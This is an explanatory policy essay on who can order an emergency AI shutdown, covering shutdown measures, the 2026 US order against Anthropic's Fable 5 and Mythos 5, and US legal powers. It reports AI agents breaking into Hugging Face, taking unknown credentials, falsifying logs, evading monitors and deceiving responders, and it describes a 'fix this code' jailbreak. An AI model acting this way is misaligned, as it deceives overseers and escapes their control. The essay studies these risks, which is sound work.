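# Who may order an emergency AI shutdown, on what evidence, and at what cost

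## What an emergency AI shutdown involves

An emergency AI shutdown is the forced halt of an AI system, or of the computers, electricity or networks it runs on, because the people responsible for the system can no longer control it. The term covers acts as different as an engineer canceling one program's passwords and a utility cutting power to a warehouse full of servers. Companies can do much of this voluntarily. A stop order is a government instruction that makes a shutdown compulsory. It may go to the developer, the company that built the model and normally controls its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or to an infrastructure provider, meaning a data-center operator, cloud company, network carrier or utility on which the system depends.

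The usual name for this is "kill switch", a term from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a piece for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes safety systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. In 2026 members of Congress proposed something similar for AI, a bipartisan bill that would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Scientific American, September 2026).

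### Loss of control, misuse and ordinary failure

The emergency is a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, defines this as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the unintended results could be catastrophic. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, adopts that definition and distinguishes loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm, as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware. In an ordinary failure, the system breaks. In both cases, a court or regulator can order the owner to act. After a loss of control, the owner may be easy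 to find and willing to comply, but unable to do so.

The boundary is less clear in practice. If a developer could stop its system but refuses to for commercial reasons, that is a fairly ordinary legal problem, and the usual remedy is a court order. Colgan and colleagues still count such a refusal among the ways a shutdown could stall, because a court takes time.

Definitions of loss of control also differ in strictness. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel set a lower bar, describing a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant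 loss of control’*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the term to the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode fits the panel's definition well enough, but it fits the Safety Report's only if regaining control was extremely costly, which people could dispute for months. An official whose powers depended on the term would need to know which definition applied, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

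Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial from accidental losses of control, which may need different remedies. In an adversarial loss of control, the system works to undermine human control and adapts to whatever the responders do. In an accidental one, many AI agents might interact faster than people can supervise them and cause something like a stock-market flash crash. Breaking the connections between the agents ends an accidental incident, but an adversarial system may have prepared for that response.

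### The ladder of measures

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six levels, from precise, cheap measures to grid disconnection, which they put last because it is the least precise and most costly.

The first step is detection and monitoring by the developer and the deployer (the company that puts the model to work, often a different firm). Monitoring doesn't halt anything by itself, but the later steps are of little use until somebody notices a problem. It fails when the system conceals its activity or when nobody is watching closely enough. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* cites test results for Anthropic's automated monitoring from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model. Of 40 simulated attacks, 20 went undetected in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes computing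 power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

The next measures are voluntarily disconnecting the system from the network and revoking its credentials. An AI agent uses passwords, access tokens and keys to get into other computers, and the developer or cloud provider can cancel these or take the system offline. But they can revoke only the credentials they know about, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

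The third rung is shutting down the model itself, which the developer controls. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists milder options to use first, including blocking particular users, capping the number of outputs per hour, removing features and barring high-stakes uses. A developer can now stop a model quickly on its own machines. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI has installed across its research computers. Each research job registers and receives an identifier. Before the model answers a request from that job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the check fails and output ends within 35 seconds. Model output also stops if Control Room goes down.

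None of this works on a copy running on somebody else's computers, because the software there would never make the check. Colgan and colleagues give escaped copies as the reason for failure at this rung. O'Brien and colleagues had set much the same limit three years earlier, excluding openly released models from their scheme because a developer can hardly enforce restrictions on them.

If the developer cannot act, the data-center operator can shut down the facility. The engineering is easy at this scale. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall. But the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order to compel an unwilling operator takes time. Someone also has to identify the right facility, which is part of attribution, the work of establishing which system caused an incident, who runs it and where. Running a model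 takes far less computing power than training one, so the places where a rogue system might be running are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

Compelled network disconnection leaves the machines running but cuts them off from outside networks. The connections are controlled by private parties: transit providers (carriers that move traffic between networks), internet exchanges (where networks meet), and colocation operators (which rent out space in shared data centers). Officials would have to reach all of them and close every path, since one missed path keeps the system connected. Colgan and colleagues judge the available legal powers ill-suited to the task, untested, or both.

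The most drastic step is to disconnect a data center from the grid, which is up to the utility, the grid operator or the government. Data centers keep backup power on site to survive the loss of the grid, and it kept them running in two recent events. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) summarizes the Brown findings as showing that US electricity law offers essentially no way to power down a data center rapidly. The agent may also be using computers abroad, as Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, said in an interview reported in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*.

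Cutting power would help in fewer situations than its popularity suggests. Colgan and colleagues have in mind a moderately capable system running on identifiable hardware, with no developer able to stop the software. They reason that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. Cutting power is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

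An adversarial system could make several of the six rungs fail together, so they are not independent layers of protection. Colgan and colleagues identify four ways the earlier rungs could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned its operators' credentials and monitoring against them, or nobody agrees in time that control is gone. If each had a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, all four would coincide once in 10,000 incidents. But a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown, corrupt the computers that would carry it out, and falsify the monitoring, all in the same week. The true probability could therefore be far higher.

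### Narrow and blunt versions of each measure

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options by "intervention level", from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has its "intervention owners", the people with the technical control to carry out a measure, who need not be the system's developer or owner. Every level includes both narrow and broad measures, so the level alone does not determine how much damage a measure does. A network operator can temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections among many. Someone working on the infrastructure can disconnect one chip or an entire data center.

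Commercial products already offer this range. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, Axios reports, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer company's whole account.

The ladder is therefore only a rough ranking of how much a stop harms people and services with no connection to the dangerous system. Cutting power to one rack of servers harms them less than blocking a large cloud company's addresses, though power sits above networks on the ladder. Gruetzemacher ranks by breadth instead. His Class 0 covers anything up to a single data center, Class 1 covers computing clusters, cloud regions and networks, and Class 2 is the widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. He expects that shutting down two or three sites would rarely be enough, because an incident too big for one data center probably involves scattered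 copies or many cooperating agents. If he is right, a decision-maker who closes one data center without ending the incident may have only much broader shutdowns left to try.

### Capability, authority and evidence

The term "kill switch" combines three questions: whether anyone can stop the system, who may order it stopped, and what that person has to know first. In a factory, these questions are hardly separate. One big switch shuts off all the machines, as Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall, and the worker next to it can see a hand caught in the press and has permission to use the switch. With AI, the person who can see the problem, the person with the legal power to order a shutdown, and the person who controls the switch may work for three organizations that have never been in contact.

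Whether an emergency shutdown is feasible depends on its scale. Vermeer considers a local cutoff technically trivial and a global one "almost impossible". Nitzberg suggests partly closing this gap by designing data-center chips to stop unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute. This would be a powerful switch for the chips that had it, but it would also halt machines that were working properly whenever the message failed to arrive.

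Companies often control the means of shutting down their AI systems, so who has the authority to order a shutdown is a separate question. According to DW, the "kill switch" in the proposed US legislation would involve the affected company disabling or throttling its own technical processes, rather than a physical device. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some proposals would also let officials order a shutdown, and Anthropic had already received a government order in June 2026. Without an order, a company may choose not to shut a system down even when it can. "The incentives are just not aligned," Vermeer told Hall, citing the competitive and operational costs of a shutdown.

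Feldgoise and colleagues list the facts an order may require someone to establish: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. A law would normally set some of these as its trigger, the event or finding required before a stop order. Answering one of the three questions does little to answer the others. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

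### False alarms and missed emergencies

People may have to decide whether to shut down an AI before they have all the information. They might order a shutdown when there is no real emergency (a false alarm), or order one too late or not at all when there is (a missed emergency). Waiting for better evidence makes false alarms rarer but missed emergencies more common, so a rule for acting under doubt has to favor one error over the other.

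Under OpenAI's rule for its own training runs and tests, when monitoring flags an agent's behavior, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. This seems sensible when a mistaken pause only interrupts an experiment.

Gruetzemacher favors automatic circuit breakers for accidental incidents, modeled on the rules that halt stock trading in a steep fall, because people can investigate and reset them quickly. The same rule would be reckless for a regional power cut. For Class 2 measures he mostly rejects automation because of what a false positive would do. He asks instead for extremely high-confidence verification and the highest level of political authorization, though he concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to arrive quickly. He allows automatic breakers with extreme thresholds where the incident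 has already crippled people's ability to respond. That exception is hard to reconcile with his worry about false positives, but it is also hard to see what else would work.

Colgan and colleagues imagine an incident that raises all three questions. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm falsified logs. Suppose one of the hospitals notices first and calls a government official at two in the morning.

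The developer has no operational control over the agent. The firm could stop it, but the firm's logs look clean and it thinks the hospital is mistaken. The data-center operator could disconnect the right machines in minutes, but the firm is a paying tenant and no one has ordered the operator to act. The official has one hospital's report, which the firm's logs appear to contradict, and she can't yet tell whether the agent is also running somewhere else. If she waits until morning for confirmation, the agent keeps its access to the utilities for another night. If she has the whole building cut off and the culprit turns out to be a thief with a stolen password, every other tenant will have lost its servers unnecessarily. She could ask for only the firm's machines to be disconnected, which would do much less harm if she is wrong but might leave copies running if she is right.

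## Orders to the company that runs the model

When a developer still controls its model, an official's simplest option is to order the developer to switch it off. The US government did roughly this in June 2026 to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Officials feared misuse rather than a loss of control, so nobody had to find out whether a model would resist. They did have to choose a law to act under, and none fitted well. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

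### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that spot risky requests. The classifiers sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. According to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

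On the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The models were still running when the deadline passed. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the phone call and less than five after the written order.

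Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it must get a license before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to shut anything down, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

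Officials seem to have wanted the order to make the model unavailable. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a newsletter post by thezvi, relays a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Lutnick and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When Amodei said the order meant the company couldn't have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### What the government knew and what it kept private

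Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. In her account, which thezvi quotes, the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers then asked it to "fix this code". They turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

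Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Moussouris reached a similar view, telling Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. If they are right, the order added very little security, because an attacker could have used another model.

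The government still has a reasonable case. A bypass that produced something harmless on Thursday might have produced something dangerous the following week, and officials had no quick way to rule this out. thezvi proposes choosing real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, then checking whether the bypass gets Fable to help an attacker. Officials who wanted to act within a day could hardly have run this test first, but they could have run it in the week after they acted.

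Officials may also have been reacting to Anthropic's refusal as much as to the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Press reports collected by Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also mention a fear of unauthorized Chinese access. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

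The government never published the letter, and the reporters who saw copies described it differently. A Bloomberg report in the Straits Times says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Both accounts can be true if he stated the risk that the regulation requires but offered no facts to support it. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence.

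Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asking for the missing material. They asked which technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Maldonado complains in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that even after the settlement there was no published standard for what had prompted the order or what had satisfied the government.

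Anthropic obeyed under protest. It argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards), so recalling models whenever a narrow jailbreak is found would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

In February, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the selective use of export controls on a firm that the administration already disfavored. While the evidence was secret, outsiders could only take the security concern on trust. The earlier dispute made that harder, though it doesn't prove that the concern was a pretext.

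### How access returned, and who went without

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and for the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention Fable, and he reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos remained limited to approved organizations.

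To get the model restarted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises go well beyond fixing one bypass. The government was free to ask for more because there was no published condition for restarting the model.

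Everyone who used Fable lost access, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Mythos users lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own networks. British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when access ended, according to Maldonado. According to reports quoted by thezvi, Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British users and the administration refused. One official called the idea of exempting even a close ally "completely illogical". The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, also lost access.

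Customers had little recourse against Anthropic. Its standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the resulting losses, according to a British legal commentary on Mondaq.

### Export-control law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreigners. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually lists controlled items in published rules, but it can act faster by notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for particular exports. BIS sent Nvidia such letters about products for China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

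Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, requires an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. A senior BIS official can give notice under this section orally and confirm it in writing within two working days, which is quick enough for an emergency. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

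The required finding is therefore about who might obtain the technology, not whether anyone can still control it. An official faced with a runaway model would have to describe the emergency as a danger of foreign acquisition, which might be true but would usually be irrelevant.

Export control law was an awkward fit even for Fable. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, since the regulation concerns particular countries. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. People use Fable this way, sending it questions while the model stays on the provider's computers. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that some members thought existing law did not cover it. According to an essay on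 the Harvard Law Review blog, the regulations also exclude widely disseminated software, which gives Anthropic another plausible defense.

Such an order gets little review before it takes effect. The House members cited a provision requiring interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

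Court review after an order is narrow too. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions. Companies can still argue that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order vacated, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. thezvi thought Anthropic would plausibly have won if it could get a judge to consider the merits, but that suing might have ended any chance of a settlement.

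As written, this power cannot stop a model used only by Americans inside the United States. It stopped Fable for Americans because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A company that checked citizenship could have kept serving its American customers, and a company testing an unreleased model with only American staff would need no license. That is a serious gap, because a system may escape before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested.

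### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The President has a more drastic option under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) lists IEEPA among the authorities that may be relevant to AI. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and departments such as Treasury or Commerce carry out the prohibition. He might be able to sign both the declaration and the prohibition in one evening.

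The first difficulty is the requirement that the threat have a foreign source. If a model built in California escapes because of a fault in its training, the threat is domestic, at least until a foreign government steals or directs the model. The President would get some deference on whether the source is foreign, but he would have to address the question.

The act also bars the president from regulating, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress had in mind materials such as publications and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's answers are also information, which seems right for a chatbot that explains tax law. The government would have a stronger case if the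 model were an agent moving money or breaking into computers, since those are actions, even though the agent performs them by producing text. The exemption also doesn't cover some exports that other laws control for security reasons. It is unclear how a court would treat an AI model.

Courts can decide whether officials have stayed within the act, as they did with TikTok. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a joint resolution, though the President can veto it. These checks would apply only after a shutdown had begun.

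IEEPA applies to a model used only by Americans if a foreign interest is involved, and officials read "interest" broadly. A foreign customer's contract or a foreign company's ownership of the servers might qualify. An American company that ran the model on its own machines for American customers would have a strong argument that the act did not apply.

### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put contracts he considers necessary for the national defense ahead of other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. Neither power requires a foreign connection. "National defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents have delegated these powers to departments, and Commerce handles most industrial products and services. Before Commerce can act, Defense, Energy or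 Homeland Security must determine in writing that the program serves the national defense.

This law is meant to get companies to supply things, so an official would more naturally use it to keep a model running for the military than to shut one down. The closest thing it has to a stop order is in the Commerce Department's allocation rules, which let the department direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of particular facilities. Read literally, that could include telling a developer not to run a certain model on its computers.

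But the rules reserve allocation for shortages, and a dangerous model is not scarce. The department may use allocation only when giving priority to defense contracts would not secure enough supply, or would severely disrupt the wider economy. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. Officials could claim that the computing power is scarce and that they need it for something else, but this would be a pretext, and a court might well see it as one.

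A company can ask Commerce for an exception and appeal a refusal, but it has to comply while it waits. Congress has renewed most of the act for limited terms, so officials need to check before an emergency whether the power will be in force. In principle, they could use the act to stop a model that only Americans use, which they cannot reliably do with export controls or IEEPA. They would have to rely on the shortage argument to do so.

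The Defense Production Act may be more useful for obtaining evidence than for ordering a shutdown. It lets the government demand information from companies, and in 2023 the Biden administration used it to require reports from developers training very large models. An official could use the same power to find out what a developer knows before deciding whether to order a shutdown.

### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary stops

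None of these statutes was written for a runaway AI, and the administration's own AI policy did not fill the gap. On June 2, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Perez finds nothing in the order about who may halt a deployment. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order does tell the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that does not help when no person is directing the system. The order could not have created a power to stop models, since a President needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. Several bills in Congress would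 explicitly grant that power.

The government's remaining option is to seek the company's cooperation. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Fortune (2026) reports that it did so at the administration's request and released the model generally in July. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements with developers and writes that OpenAI complied "under protest". No law required OpenAI to agree, but its main competitor had lost two models two weeks earlier after refusing a request. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review process is. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration, which is hard to reconcile with the executive order.

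Requests have advantages over orders. Officials can make them by phone and limit them to the specific problem, and requests can also cover American users and unreleased models. Maldonado thinks the June dispute should have started with a request: a confidential disclosure to Anthropic and a fixed period for repairs, with an order only if the repairs failed. The June 26 arrangement for Mythos shows that a partial restriction was workable, at least once officials had listed acceptable users. Maldonado also worries that companies will share less about their models' weaknesses if the government responds with recalls.

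It is harder to establish how often companies stop harmful systems without being told to. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, informational, economic and societal harms mostly continued for lack of legal authority or an institution to exercise it. For agentic systems and physical harm, mostly the technical ability to stop was missing. Public incident reports may well omit cases where a company quietly switched a system off, so the 80% could be too high. Still, for the agentic systems that are most likely to escape their developers' control, a better statute alone would not have led to many more stops.

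In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez notes that the proposal covers how fast companies develop new models but not how anyone would stop one already running. An evaluator inside the company might learn sooner that something was wrong, but under the proposal as Perez describes it, the company would still decide whether to switch the model off.

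## US powers over data centers, electricity and networks

If the developer can't or won't stop its model, officials have to turn to the companies that supply the data center, electricity and network connections. Colgan and colleagues imagine an incident in which a firm builds a hacking agent from a developer's model. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell with the model, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on. The agent opens new accounts under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full inventory of its access. By the time a hospital complains, neither canceling passwords nor calling the developer would stop the agent.

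Perez notes that Congress has passed no law for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws impose reporting, assessment or disclosure duties on companies but give no one the power to halt a system. To stop one, officials would have to use a power that Congress created to deal with fraud, blackouts or war.

### Court orders and warrants

The data-center operator is the best target for a shutdown order because it can disconnect the firm's machines without disconnecting other tenants. If it refuses, the fastest civil remedy is a temporary restraining order. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn statements give specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before a hearing could be held. Judges take such requests at night and by telephone when necessary, so an order can come within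 hours. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction lasts longer but requires notice to the other side. To get one, the government must show that it will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without an injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor granting it.

To get either order, the government needs a legal claim against someone, and danger alone isn't enough. The most useful statute is probably 18 U.S.C. 1345, which lets the Attorney General sue to stop an ongoing or imminent fraud. The judge may then take whatever action is warranted to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury". The agent's sham consulting fees look like wire fraud, which the statute covers.

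The Justice Department has used this law to switch off software. In April 2011 it sued 13 unnamed people over Coreflood, a malicious program that stole passwords from about two million computers. A federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the program. The case is a good precedent for a fast, court-approved remote shutdown, but it worked because Coreflood took its commands from a server that the government could replace. An AI agent that plans its own steps may have no such server.

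Proving intent is the bigger problem. Fraud requires a person who means to defraud, and the main offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, require someone to act knowingly or intentionally. In the Brown scenario, falsified logs lead the firm to think the agent is behaving. The government can't sue the agent itself, because an AI agent isn't a legal person. It could tell the firm what the agent is doing and argue that anyone who keeps it running after that is acting knowingly. That argument seems respectable but is untested for an autonomous system.

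A public nuisance claim, which alleges an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, would not require proof of fraudulent intent. State attorneys general regularly bring such suits. The federal government has a precedent in *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a national railroad strike without relying on any statute that expressly authorized the suit. The Court reasoned that the government could sue to protect interstate commerce and the mail. That reasoning applies fairly well to an agent breaking into hospitals and utilities across state lines, though many later judges have been wary of reading *Debs* broadly.

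An order against the firm also has to cover the data-center operator. Rule 65 binds the parties, their agents and anyone "in active concert" with them who has notice of the order. An operator that keeps supplying power and bandwidth after reading the order might qualify, but it would be simpler to name the operator as a defendant or get a separate order under the All Writs Act of 1789. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge use that act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed, partly because the help was not burdensome. Disconnecting a rack of servers is a modest request by that standard. The FBI made a much larger request in 2016, when it wanted Apple to write new software to open a dead attacker's iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

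Federal agents can also enter a data center with a criminal warrant. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a magistrate judge can issue one, by telephone if necessary, to seize property used to commit a crime. Agents need probable cause to believe that a crime occurred and that the property is at a particular place, but they don't need to suspect the building's owner or know who the criminal is. A warrant is therefore easier to get before officials know what caused the computer break-ins, when they may honestly suspect a thief with a stolen password. If they already know that no human intended the break-ins, it's less clear that they can show a crime occurred.

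Since 2016, Rule 41 has also allowed one judge to authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts during a hacking investigation. In April 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to copy and then delete malicious files from hundreds of privately owned email servers. A similar warrant could help clean up the organizations the AI agent had broken into. But the FBI knew the names and locations of the files it deleted in 2021, and an AI agent that logs in with valid passwords may leave no comparable files to delete.

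Seizing hardware can also disrupt customers who are not the target. In June 2011, FBI agents interested in one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne took three enclosures of equipment from a data center in Virginia. The company's chief executive said the servers belonged to "tens of clients", and several unrelated websites went down. Ordering the operator to disconnect particular machines would do less damage than a raid, if the operator cooperates and can identify them.

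The Fourth Amendment lets officers enter a data center without a warrant when waiting would endanger lives. This is the fastest route, and it would probably apply if the agent were interfering with hospital equipment. Officers would have to justify the entry afterward, and courts expect them to do no more than the emergency requires. The exception removes only the need for a warrant, so it doesn't oblige technicians to show officers what to disconnect.

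Courts are therefore a better option than talk of a missing "kill switch" suggests, at least when officials know where the system is running. A judge can sign an order in an hour, but only after someone produces sworn facts. In the Brown scenario, the government has a hospital's complaint, but the tenant is paying and its logs look clean. Investigators might need days to show that the logs are false, and a better statute would do little to speed up that work.

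### Electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the best-known emergency power over the grid. The Secretary of Energy can use it in wartime, or after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The department can act without notice or a hearing, as the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains, so an order could go out the day the Secretary decides on it.

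The section limits what an emergency order can contain. It covers temporary connections between facilities and the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity, all of which are ways of getting power to people. To cut off a data center, a government lawyer would have to argue that telling a utility to deliver power to everybody else is a kind of delivery order. That might succeed in a real shortage, because the data center's share would supply other customers. The argument is very weak when power is plentiful and the government objects only to what the customer's computers are doing. The phrase "other causes" doesn't strengthen the argument, because it expands the reasons for declaring an emergency but not the list of permitted orders.

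Recent orders have also made courts more alert to creative uses of the section. The Energy Department issued 21 orders under it between 1977 and 2024, each in response to a short-term crisis such as extreme heat or a hurricane. It has issued 61 in the last two years. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen 2026) describes the Trump administration using a power designed for war and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring aging coal plants. In May 2025, for instance, the department ordered a 1,560-megawatt coal plant in Michigan to stay available, a week before it was due to close. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the department's interpretation of "emergency" and vacated an order that had kept the plant running. Treating a rogue AI as an electricity emergency would also be an unusual reading of the word.

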